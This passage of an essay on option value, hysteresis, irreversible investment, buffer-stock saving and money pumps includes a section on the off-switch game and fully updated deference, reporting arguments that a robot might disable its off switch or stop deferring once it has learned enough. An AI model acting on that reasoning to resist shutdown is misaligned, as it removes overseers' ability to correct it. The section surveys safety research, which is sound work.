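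The width also depends on how the price behaves. Prices that follow Dixit's random walk can drift anywhere, but many real prices tend to return to a normal level. Tvedt (2022), in *Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that this tendency affects the variance of the price, and higher variance strengthens the firm's inertia. It also affects expected cash flow, which changes how attractive it is to be active rather than idle. Tsekrekos (2010), in *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty*, concluded that models of industry-wide investment should not use the simpler random walk to approximate such prices. Dixit's triggers are thus a poor guide to a market unless its price follows a random walk.

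### Why history matters

Within the band, the current price does not determine whether the firm is active. Suppose the price is 1.20 and the firm is idle. If the price rises to 1.50, the firm enters, and it stays active when the price falls back to 1.20. If the price then drops to 0.70, the firm exits, and it stays idle when the price returns to 1.20. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause.

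Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, argued that real firms behave in much the same way. They wait to invest until the price is substantially above their long-run average cost, and they stay in business through long periods of operating losses. These observations fit the theory, but managers who simply disliked change would behave the same way.

Hysteresis makes it hard to infer what an agent wants from what it holds. An agent may hold a resource because conditions favoured acquiring it years ago, and may not want to acquire the same resource today.

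### After an accidental loss

An agent inside the inaction band keeps a resource it receives by luck and does not replace one it loses by accident.

Suppose the agent in the two-day example has the item and someone offers 8 for it. The agent refuses, since its selling limit is 8.33. That afternoon a fire destroys the item, and a shop offers an identical one for 2. The agent refuses again, since its buying limit is 1.67. It has even less reason to buy if the replacement would provide no more use today, because it has already had today's use from the original. The agent will buy a replacement tomorrow if the item turns out to be worth 10.

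The same happens to Dixit's firm. If its plant burns down when the price is 1.20, the firm loses its holding value of 2.96. Rebuilding costs 4, so the firm waits until the price reaches 1.47, even though it would have kept the old plant running until the price fell to 0.77. The holding value rises from zero at the lower price to 4 at the higher one. Between those prices, the firm neither enters nor leaves, because the holding value is less than the 4 it would pay to enter and more than the zero it would get by leaving.

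An agent with an inaction band corrects neither windfalls nor losses, so whether its total holdings grow depends on which is more common. If it defended its holdings for their own sake, it would rebuild them at once after a loss.

Some agents never replace what they give up. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (Xia and Yao, 2026) analyses a firm that can switch between two levels of advertising and pays a fixed cost each time. The more intensive level costs more to run but builds up more goodwill among customers. Depending on the costs and revenues, the best policy is either to settle permanently on one level, sometimes after an initial switch, or to switch when goodwill crosses certain thresholds. One of these thresholds can be infinite. If it is the threshold for resuming intensive advertising, the firm may advertise intensively for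 years, but once goodwill falls far enough for it to cut back, it never resumes, however much goodwill recovers.

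## Whether keeping what arrives makes holdings grow

If an agent keeps its windfalls and does not replace its accidental losses, its total holdings depend partly on chance. A simple model with illustrative figures can separate the effect of the agent's reluctance from the effect of the rates at which resources arrive and are lost.

### A model of windfalls and losses

Suppose there are many items an agent could hold, such as access rights to different archives. In each period, each item the agent lacks arrives as a windfall with probability g. The agent accidentally loses each item it holds with probability l, for example because a licence lapses, and deliberately releases it with probability r. The agent never buys anything.

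If the agent holds a share s of all the items, then in an average period it gains g(1 − s) of them and loses (l + r)s. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

g(1 − s) = (l + r)s, which gives s = g/(g + l + r)

The table shows this long-run share for four agents, and how much of it each agent has reached after 10 and 20 periods when starting with nothing.

| Agent | g | l | r | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | Long run |
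|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never releases, frequent accidents | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Never releases, rare accidents | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 38% | 59% | 83% |
| Hedges | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 35% | 51% | 62.5% |
| Releases readily | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 18% | 19% | 19% |

The hedging agent ends up with more than three times as much as the agent that gives things up readily, although both receive windfalls at the same rate and neither seeks anything. Reluctance to give things up can therefore make holdings grow without any effort to acquire more.

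How much keeping items matters depends on the accident rate. The agent in the first row never gives anything up, yet it ends up with less than the hedging agent because it has five times as many accidents. If accidents took a fifth of an agent's holdings each period, hedging would give a long-run share of 19% and ready release a share of 11%, so the gap would be much smaller. An agent ends up with more than half of the possible items only if g is greater than l + r.

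Holdings level off in every row. As the agent adds items, fewer are left to arrive and it has more to lose, so gains shrink and losses grow until they match. Each period, the hedging agent closes 8% of the remaining gap between its holdings and its long-run share of 62.5% of the items. If it started with 90%, its holdings would fall towards that share, even though it would be just as reluctant to give up any one item. If windfalls stopped, it would lose 3% of its holdings each period and have half of them left after about 23 periods.

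A growing total is therefore poor evidence of how an agent treats what it has. After ten periods, the hedging agent holds 35% of the items and the agent that never releases anything holds 38%. An observer would have trouble telling the two apart by their totals, and would learn more by watching whether each releases items it turns out not to need.

### Where the release rate comes from

In the model, r is fixed, but a hedging agent keeps an item while it doesn't yet know whether the item is useful, and lets it go if the item turns out not to be.

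The research group's unrequested archive access has a 0.2 probability of being worth 10, and the group can surrender it for free. Suppose that such rights keep arriving with g at 0.05 and l at 0.01, each with the same odds, and that each period the group has a one in ten chance of learning what is in an archive it has access to. In the long run, the group holds 57.7% of the possible rights, made up of 38.5% that it knows are useful and 19.2% that it is still unsure about. Its average release rate is 0.027, close to the figure for the hedging agent in the table.

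If the news came five times as fast, the group would hold 51.9% of the rights and be unsure about only 4.7%. Hedging adds to an agent's holdings only while the agent remains unsure, and in the long run this group holds most of its rights because it uses them.

The group will wait for news only if the fee for waiting is less than the expected benefit. With a one in ten chance of news each period, and a one in five chance that the news is good, waiting one period brings an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2. The group therefore keeps every right it is unsure about when the fee is 0.1 per period, but at the original fee of 1 it would surrender each one on arrival and accumulate nothing.

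The cost of keeping each resource can also rise with the number held. In the original example, where the news comes the next day, access is worth 2 before the fee. Suppose the same few staff have to secure all the data, so that the first right costs 0.1 to keep, the second 0.2, and so on. The twentieth right then costs 2, so the group gains nothing from it and turns down any more until it has given some up. An agent can therefore be reluctant to give up any of its first few resources but indifferent to the next one.

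### What could remove the ceiling

Holdings level off in the model partly because the list of possible items is fixed. If the list keeps growing, an agent that holds a steady share of it will hold more and more items.

Resources that bring in more resources have a stronger effect. Money earns interest, and an agent can use computing time to earn the means to pay for more. Suppose that there is no fixed list, that five new resources arrive from outside each period, and that each resource the agent holds brings in b more. The total T then changes each period by:

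5 + bT − (l + r)T

The total levels off at 5/(l + r − b) if b is less than l + r, and grows without limit if b is greater. The table compares the hedging agent (l + r = 0.03) with the agent that releases readily (l + r = 0.21).

| New resources per resource held (b) | Hedging agent | Agent that releases readily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Levels off at 167 | Levels off at 24 |
| 0.02 | Levels off at 500 | Levels off at 26 |
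| 0.04 | No limit | Levels off at 29 |

When b is 0.04, the hedging agent's total eventually grows by 1% a period, doubling about every 70 periods. The same rate of return barely affects the agent that releases resources readily. When resources can multiply, reluctance to part with them can therefore lead to unlimited growth instead of a modest stock. In practice, returns would probably fall as the stock grew, and the costs of keeping it might rise. Either change would again limit the stock's size.

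### Firms that cannot sell their machines

None of these agents buys its resources. An agent that does can respond to the difficulty of selling them by buying fewer. In *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, Abel and Eberly (1999) asked whether a firm that has difficulty selling its capital ends up with more or less of it, on average, than one that can sell at will.

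Both firms in their model can buy machines at a constant price, and the machines never wear out. One firm can sell its machines at that price, while the other cannot sell them at all. Demand follows the same kind of random walk as the price in Dixit's model, but with an upward trend.

The firm that can sell adjusts its stock so that the last machine earns exactly the interest on its price, which keeps the stock proportional to current demand. The firm that cannot sell, like Dixit's, requires a higher return before it buys, which Abel and Eberly called the user-cost effect. But when demand falls, this firm is left with machines it would sell if it could, which they called the hangover effect. Its stock is proportional to the highest demand it has faced.

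Suppose the firm that can sell its machines holds one per unit of demand, and the firm that can't sell buys a third fewer because it requires a higher return. If demand rises from 90 to 150 and then drops back to 90, the first firm goes from 90 machines to 150 and back to 90. The second goes from 60 to 100 and stays there, so it has fewer machines than the first while demand is high and more after demand falls.

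The ratio of the two firms' expected long-run stocks is C × H. The user-cost factor, C, is the ratio of their stocks when both start out, before either has any unwanted machines. It lies between 0.37 and 1. The hangover factor, H, is the expected value of the highest demand so far divided by the expected value of current demand. It starts at 1 and rises over time towards:

H = 1 + σ²/(2μ)

Here μ is the trend in demand and σ is its volatility. H stays below 2 because Abel and Eberly considered only cases in which μ exceeds σ²/2. They gave formulas for the long-run ratio in two contrasting cases, and the two factors come from those formulas.

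| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in demand (μ) | 2.5% | 9% |
| Volatility (σ) | 20% | 42% |
| User-cost factor (C) | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Hangover factor (H) | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Long-run ratio (C × H) | 1.20 | 0.86 |

The interest rate is 10% in both cases. With slow growth, the firm that cannot sell starts with a third less capital than the other firm but ends up with 20% more on average. With fast growth, it starts with less than half as much and still has 14% less in the long run. In the examples that Abel and Eberly plotted, the two effects almost cancelled out.

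Greater uncertainty strengthens both effects, so it does not determine whether irreversibility raises or reduces capital. Faster growth in demand, with volatility unchanged, weakens both effects, but it weakens the hangover effect more because a growing firm soon finds a use for its idle machines. Abel and Eberly therefore expected irreversibility to reduce capital mainly in firms with fast-growing demand, especially where interest rates are low.

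Other economists took earlier work by Bentolila and Bertola to mean that irreversibility always raises a firm's long-run capital stock. Bentolila and Bertola multiplied the firm's average capital per unit of demand by current demand. Abel and Eberly showed that this overstates the average stock, because capital per unit of demand is highest when demand is low. Judging accumulation by how much idle equipment firms have in a slump would be a similar mistake.

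The user-cost effect doesn't apply to an agent that receives only windfalls, because it pays nothing for them and, if disposal is free, takes no risk by accepting them. Only the hangover effect remains, so the agent's reluctance to give up resources raises its holdings. For an agent that buys, the outcome depends on how much it cuts its purchases. In the model of windfalls and losses, g would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.007 for the hedging agent to hold as little as the one that releases readily.

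### Savers who stop at a target

A cautious saver need not accumulate without limit, even though savings earn interest. In *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, Deaton (1991) studied consumers who cannot borrow and are impatient, meaning roughly that they would spend more than their income if it were certain and they could borrow. When good and bad years come at random, these consumers hold a buffer stock of assets to protect their spending in bad years. If one bad year tends to follow another, the buffer works less well and costs more in forgone spending.

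*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) reports Deaton's finding that impatient consumers who face only permanent changes in income end up with no buffer. Savings can carry someone through a bad year but cannot replace a lost income forever. Uncertainty about income is therefore not enough to make an impatient person save.

Carroll (2001) explained in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* why the buffer stops growing. Impatience makes the consumer want to spend now, while prudence makes the consumer want protection against bad luck. Prudence weakens as savings rise, because someone with ample savings can already cope with a bad year. The consumer's target is the level of savings at which the two motives balance. The consumer saves when below the target and spends the excess when above it.

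This motive differs from option value because it requires risk aversion. Carroll assumed modest risk aversion, enough to make a consumer indifferent between $66,666 for certain and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. The consumers in the model earn 4% interest and discount future wellbeing at about 4% a year. Each year they have a one in 200 chance of earning nothing, and otherwise their income varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of about 20%. Carroll simulated a population of these consumers at three rates of income growth.

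| Income growth per year | Average savings, in years of normal income | Share of a small windfall spent within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.43 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.52 | 28% |
| 0 | 2.26 | 6% |

At 3% income growth, the average consumer holds about five months' income. People who expect to earn more later are keener to spend now, so they keep a smaller reserve. They also spend about a third of any windfall in the first year. Their release rate rises as their holdings move above their target, whereas in the model of windfalls and losses it was the same at every level of holdings.

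Easy access to credit can replace the reserve almost entirely. In another version of Carroll's model, income has a 5% chance of halving for a year, and nothing worse can happen. At 3% growth, consumers who cannot borrow hold average savings of 0.28 years' income. If they can borrow up to 0.3 years' income at the ordinary interest rate, their average savings fall to −0.03, a small net debt. Being able to borrow reduces the need to hold savings, just as a low reacquisition cost reduces the need to keep a single item.

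A target exists only if consumers are impatient enough. Carroll's condition is:

(interest factor × patience factor)^(1/ρ) < income growth factor

The interest factor is 1.04, the patience factor is 0.96 and ρ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, so the left side is 0.9992. This is well below 1.03, the growth factor when income grows by 3%, but only just below 1, the factor when income does not grow. Consumers with no income growth barely satisfy the condition, which is why they save so much. *Household Saving in LDCs*, on saving in less developed countries, described consumers who do not satisfy it. They are patient, or earn enough on their assets to overcome their impatience, so they tend to put off spending and build up assets over time.

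Real households fit the theory only in part. Carroll compared the model with a 1995 survey of American households headed by someone aged 25 to 50, leaving out the self-employed and not counting housing wealth. The median household had savings of 0.29 years' income, not far from the model's 0.40 at 3% growth. But the mean was 1.02, more than twice the model's 0.43, so some households held far more than a buffer. A 1992 study by Carroll and colleagues, cited in Duffy (2025), provides separate evidence for the precautionary motive. It found that the level of saving is closely associated with expectations about future unemployment.

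The target is a ratio of savings to income, so the buffer has no fixed cap and grows as income grows. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* found that spending also grows, on average, at the same rate as labour income, whatever the consumer's tastes.

Even the ratio of resources to income can grow without limit if permanent changes in income are large enough. In Carroll and Shanker's main numerical example, a very wealthy consumer's ratio is multiplied by 0.98 in an average year, so it falls back towards a target. If the variance of permanent changes in income is four times as large, the multiplier becomes about 1.01 and there is no target. This happens because a fall in income raises the ratio by more than an equal percentage rise lowers it, so bigger swings push the average ratio up even though the consumer has not become more cautious.

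Total savings can still grow at the same rate as total income in this case, since the people whose ratios rise because their incomes have fallen account for a smaller part of the economy. Deaths limit total savings further. Carroll and Shanker found that when nobody inherits, total savings outgrow total income only if survivors' savings grow fast enough to offset both deaths and income growth. If 2% of people died each year and incomes grew by 1%, survivors' savings would have to grow by just over 3% a year.

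## When uncertainty favours giving a resource up

An agent has more reason to give up a resource that is burdensome to keep or easy to replace, as the example of archive access showed. But an uncertain agent can also gain by giving up something that is no burden to keep and impossible to get back. Someone else might use it better, keeping it may get in the way of a better opportunity, or other people may act differently once the agent no longer has it.

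### Deferring to someone who knows more

The power to act without permission is a resource, like an access right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a person to study when an agent should give this power up. The robot can take a certain action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

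Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth zero. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who knows the action's value, the person will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. By giving up control, the robot gains 3.2, the expected loss that the person prevents.

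Fisher's formula for option value gives the same 3.2. Here, though, only the person has the information. A robot that keeps control must choose without it, so the option to stop the action is worth more when the person holds it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

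If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

Waiting is worth more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 0.35. If e is 0.5, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared such an interruption to a lightning strike, which is no more likely to stop a bad action than a good one.

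Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave a more general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, a person whose only mistake is to approve bad actions can never make waiting worse than acting, because even if they approved everything, the robot would get the same 2.8 as it would by acting. A person whose only mistake is to stop good actions can do more damage, and waiting loses its advantage once they stop more than 53% of them.

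The more confident the robot is that acting will turn out well, the lower the error rate must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the chance of +10 rises to 0.9, the limit on e falls from 35% to 8%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to a customer. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to a customer who never errs is worth 40.5. Deferring becomes the worse choice if the customer errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

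Whether the agent defers therefore depends on its initial beliefs. Neth saw this as a serious problem because the model is meant to help designers who cannot specify the right goals, and the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident agent is ineffective, although an overconfident one is hard to correct.

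### When each side knows something

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The code works properly on only one version of the computer's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

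| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval and cannot say which code it has, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which can crash the computer. The best policy is therefore for the person to give up control over the older code but keep it over the newer code.

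Garber and colleagues proved that an agent loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to a person who knows nothing beyond what it knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make it best for the agent to defer less often.

Handing over a decision is also pointless if the other person won't use the chance to intervene. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, described a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the retrieval looks worth 49 on average and the operator would allow it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot takes the item without asking, even though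 it has detected the hazard. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would treat a request as a warning and stop the retrieval.

### The objection that the agent can learn and then stop deferring

A robot in the off-switch game must either choose without the person's input or let the person decide. Neth pointed out that if the robot could instead ask for the person's opinion and still make the final choice, this would never be worse than deferring, because the robot could always follow the advice.

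In the example with +10 and −8, the robot would follow the advice if the error rate were below 0.35, so keeping the final say would be worth the same as giving it up. At a higher error rate, the robot would ignore a refusal and act, so keeping the final say would be worth more. So the person's knowledge gives the robot a reason to ask for advice, but not in itself a reason to give up control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.08, and the robot would do better to disable the switch if it could learn the action's true value elsewhere at a loss of less than 0.92.

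Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other critics call the general form of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that has learned all it can from people has no more reason to defer to them, and one that expects to reach that point has a reason to avoid being switched off now. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI may have some reason to let people take over while it doesn't know the colour, but it loses that reason once it finds out, even though people never wanted the paperclips.

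The essay also reports replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. He argued that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its initial beliefs gave every better goal a probability of zero. Until it is certain, it should act cautiously and ask permission. It should also ask permission to keep observing people, since they might want it to stop, for example because observing them uses scarce resources. Russell added that an AI whose goal was only very slightly wrong would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts.

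Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to learn enough to justify asking, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have settled on goals far from what people want. Even a perfect rule would not make the AI accept being switched off, although nobody would need to switch it off.

The essay concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody can correct. On either view, uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer to a person only if it shares the person's aims, and only while the person knows something that the agent cannot learn more easily in another way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to do what is best for the person, and that getting an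 AI to do so is a difficult open problem.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved a version of the off-switch result for an AI that learns what people want from their choices. If those people sometimes err, the AI will stay under their supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want. For shutdown, they proposed instead giving shutdown instructions strict priority over every other task. An AI built this way would comply even if it had nothing left to learn, because no gain on a task could outweigh the instruction.

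### Learning by letting go, and stopping research early

The research group had an extra reason to keep its archive access when only those with access could find out what the archive contained. If the group can find out whether it needs the archive only by working without it, it has an extra reason to give up that access.

Suppose the access is equally likely to be worth +10 or −5, keeping it until tomorrow reduces the payoff by 1, and reapplying reduces it by 4. If the group will learn the true value by tomorrow in either case, keeping the access is worth 4 and giving it up is worth 3, so the group should keep it. If the group will learn the value only by giving up access, keeping it is worth 1.5, because the group must decide tomorrow without knowing the value. Giving it up is still worth 3, so the group should give it up.

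Sometimes the agent has to commit money to learn anything. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) cites earlier work by Pindyck on projects whose difficulty becomes clear only as the firm builds them. Being able to learn only by building encourages firms to invest instead of waiting.

Weeds identified a different reason for giving something up, which doesn't depend on learning. In Weeds's model, a firm with no competitors runs a research project that could produce a discovery at any moment. The firm patents the discovery and sells the patent at its current value, which follows the same kind of random walk as the price in Dixit's model. The firm can stop its research at no cost, but must pay the set-up cost again to restart.

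When the patent's value is low, a discovery would force the firm to sell cheaply and lose the chance of a better price later. The firm can avoid this by pausing its research until the value recovers. It gives up an active research project to keep the more valuable option of making the discovery at a good time.

In Weeds's numerical example, research takes two years on average to produce the discovery, and setting it up costs half as much as running it for a year. The patent's value has a volatility of 20%, and the interest rate is 5%. The table shows the patent's value relative to a break-even level of 1.00, at which the expected gain from research just covers its running cost.

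| Model | Firm starts when the value reaches | Firm stops when the value falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of costs and benefits | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| Dixit's model with equivalent costs | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Weeds's research model | 2.36 | 1.06 |

Weeds's firm stops research that still brings in more than it costs, on average. Weeds called this early stopping "reverse hysteresis". It happens only when set-up costs are low and discovery is likely to come quickly. With higher set-up costs, the expense of restarting outweighs the risk of an ill-timed discovery, and the firm carries on at a loss, as Dixit's does.

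The result also depends on the firm having to sell the patent at once and having no competitors. If it could hold the patent until the price rose, it would have much less reason to stop. If it had competitors, one of them might make the discovery during the pause.

### Giving something up to change how others act

Having fewer options can leave an agent better off if other people respond to what it could do. If nobody else reacts to the option, an agent that is free to ignore it cannot be hurt by having it.

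Suppose the research group has administrator access to a partner's computers, and the partner is deciding whether to share a dataset. The dataset is worth 6 to the group. Once it had the data, the group could use its access to gain another 3 at the partner's expense. The partner foresees this and will share the data only if the group permanently gives up the access. The group's other uses for the access are worth only 1, so giving it up brings a net gain of 5.

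A promise not to use the access would not persuade the partner if the group would gain by breaking it. Giving up the access works only if the partner can see that the group has given it up, and only if getting it back would cost at least 4, which is the 3 the group could gain at the partner's expense plus the 1 the access is otherwise worth. If it cost less, the group would take the access back as soon as it had the data, so the partner would still refuse. A resource is usually easier to give up when it can be regained at low cost, but here a low cost removes the benefit of giving it up.

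*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the option given up is the ability to disclose information. An AI helping a defender knows whether the defender is strong or weak, but the attacker does not. Without the AI, the attacker launches a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. If the AI can reveal that the defender is strong, it will, because this raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender is worse off than without the AI.

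The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to disclose nothing. Intending to stay silent would not be enough, because if the AI found that the defender was strong, it would have a reason to speak. The paper relates this to Schelling's 1960 point that information can have negative value when people respond to one another's choices.

### When the prospect of news favours keeping less

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether an agent that expects to learn more should always keep its options more open. In the model, the agent makes a first choice, receives some news, makes a second choice, and then learns the truth. Epstein examined how the best first choice changes when the news is more informative.

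When a choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to make a commitment that also fixes the second choice, the prospect of better information never strengthens the case for committing. The information can help an agent that hasn't committed, but it is no use to one that has. This may not hold if the agent chooses how much of a resource to keep.

Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between use today and tomorrow, and gives both days the same weight. Tomorrow it must put everything it has kept into one of two projects. One will quadruple the amount and the other will return it unchanged, but today they look equally promising. The table shows how much the agent should keep at different levels of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as the agent uses more.

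| Relative risk aversion | Kept if it must choose a project blind | Kept if it will know the better project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 33 |

News makes each unit of the resource more productive, which is a reason to keep more. It also makes the agent better off tomorrow, so the agent can use more today. The second effect outweighs the first when risk aversion is above 1. Epstein found the same threshold in a model of someone who spreads their wealth over three periods.

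Epstein's general condition depends on how the value of carrying forward one more unit varies with the agent's beliefs when it makes its second choice. More informative news tends to move those beliefs closer to certainty, in one direction or the other, without changing their average. If the value of an extra unit curves upwards when plotted against the beliefs, such news raises its average value and the agent should keep more; if it curves downwards, the news lowers the average and the agent should keep less. In the example, knowing which project is better raises the value of an extra unit by a third when risk aversion is 0.5, but reduces it by 60% when risk aversion is 2.

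*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised. The effect holds whenever information is worth more to an agent that has kept more flexibility. It fails if the agent is very unwilling to vary how much it uses from one period to the next, as in the bottom row of the table.

Even an agent that is indifferent to risk can commit more in advance when it expects more informative news. Epstein modelled a firm that maximises its average profit. The firm must order machines before it gets news about the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting more informative news leads the firm to order fewer machines. If they cannot, it can lead the firm to order more, because the firm needs machines in place to make good use of extra workers when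 the news is favourable.

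## Whether reluctance to give up is rational or a mistake

The agent in the two-day example refused an offer of 8 for its item and, after losing the item in a fire, refused to buy an identical one for 2. Someone who saw only these two refusals might call the agent inconsistent. Decision theorists commonly test for inconsistency by asking whether a trader could exploit the agent's choices to drain its money.

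### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with the same goods as before but less money, even though the agent willingly accepts each trade. The other trader can then repeat the series.

Suppose an agent holds at most one unit of an item. It buys at any price up to b and sells at any price from s upwards. Its purchases and sales have to alternate, so each round trip costs it at most b and brings in at least s. After n round trips, its money has changed by at least:

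n × (s − b)

The agent gains on every round trip if its buying limit is below its selling limit. With the limits of 1.67 and 8.33 from the two-day example, it makes at least 6.67 each time. The trader can make money from round trips only if the agent's buying limit is above its selling limit. For example, if an agent buys at prices up to 8 and sells at prices from 3, the trader can sell it the item for 8, buy it back for 3, and make 5 each time.

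The argument assumes that the buying and selling limits stay fixed. An agent may buy an item for 6 after good news and sell it for 1 after bad news, losing 5 on two trades that were both reasonable at the time. This isn't a money pump, because a trader cannot count on the bad news. A trader who could move the limits at will would be more dangerous, but in the two-day example, making delay or reversal easier or harder never raises the buying limit above 5 or lowers the selling limit below 5, so the agent still never pays more than it would sell for.

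The argument also covers only buying and selling. An agent that keeps paying a fee to hold something useless loses money steadily without any round trip. A hedging agent avoids this because it stops paying once waiting is no longer worthwhile.

### Missed trades and the influence of history

An agent that nobody can exploit may still miss good trades. Suppose the owner in the two-day example meets someone who would get 40% more from using the item. Its use is worth 1.4 to the newcomer today and, with equal chances, 14 or 0 tomorrow, independently of its value to the owner tomorrow. The item is worth 7 on average to the newcomer and 5 to the owner, but the newcomer will pay at most 2.33 and the owner wants at least 8.33, so they do not trade.

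If they made a final trade today, the item would yield 7 on average. If they wait, the owner uses it today, and tomorrow it can go to whichever of them values it more. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 8.6, so the pair loses nothing by not trading today, provided they do trade tomorrow if the other person values the item more than the owner does.

The gap between the owner's asking price and the newcomer's offer would cause a loss if it persisted after they learned what the item was worth. Suppose the item turns out to be worth 10 to the owner and 14 to the newcomer, but the owner still won't take less than 20. The owner then keeps the item only because the owner had it first, and together they forgo a gain of 4. This conflicts with the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain without cost will end up with the same allocation of goods whoever owned them at the start, apart from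 wealth effects.

### Three other causes of the same gap

An agent that asks more for an item than it would pay is safe from a trader who buys and sells repeatedly, whatever the reason for the gap. Motives other than hedging can produce the same gap. Suppose an item is worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and no news will arrive before the last chance to trade. A hedging agent gains nothing by waiting, so it would pay at most 5 and sell for no less than 5. Three other kinds of agent would still ask more than they would pay.

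Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Neilson, McKee and Berrens (2007), in *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, worked out the limits of an agent that counts each unit lost on a trade as heavily as λ units gained:

Buying limit = (p × H + λ × q × L) / (p + λ × q)

Selling limit = (λ × p × H + q × L) / (λ × p + q)

Here H and L are the item's high and low values, and p and q are their probabilities. If λ is 2, the agent will pay at most 3.33 for the item above and will sell it for no less than 6.67. It gives extra weight to the chance of paying for something worthless when it buys, and to the chance of giving up something worth 10 when it sells. The gap between the two prices disappears when the value is certain. In another version of loss aversion, parting with a good is itself a loss, so the gap remains even if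 the owner knows what the good is worth.

An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of options. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley described an agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If an item is worth either 10 or nothing, and the agent puts the chance of 10 between 0.3 and 0.7, the item's average value lies between 3 and 7, so the agent cannot rank it against 5 in cash. Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless a change is better under every probability in the range. It therefore buys only below 3 and sells only above 7. In 2005, Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok proposed a related theory for an agent that judges options by several criteria. It leaves its current option only for one that is better on all of them, but if it has no current option, it picks the one with the best overall score.

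Inertia protects an agent that cannot rank some of its options from a money pump. Suppose the agent prefers a mug plus a dollar to the mug alone, but cannot rank either against a pen. If it swapped freely between things it could not rank, it might trade the mug and the dollar for the pen, and then the pen for the mug, ending up a dollar poorer. An agent with inertia avoids this loss by refusing the first swap.

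The sunk-cost error is letting unrecoverable spending influence a decision about the future. Someone who paid 8 for the item may refuse to sell it for less than 8, even though it is worth only 5 on average. This error cannot explain reluctance to part with a windfall, because the owner has spent nothing on it.

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

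| Change | Hedging | Loss aversion | Incomplete preferences with inertia | Sunk-cost error |
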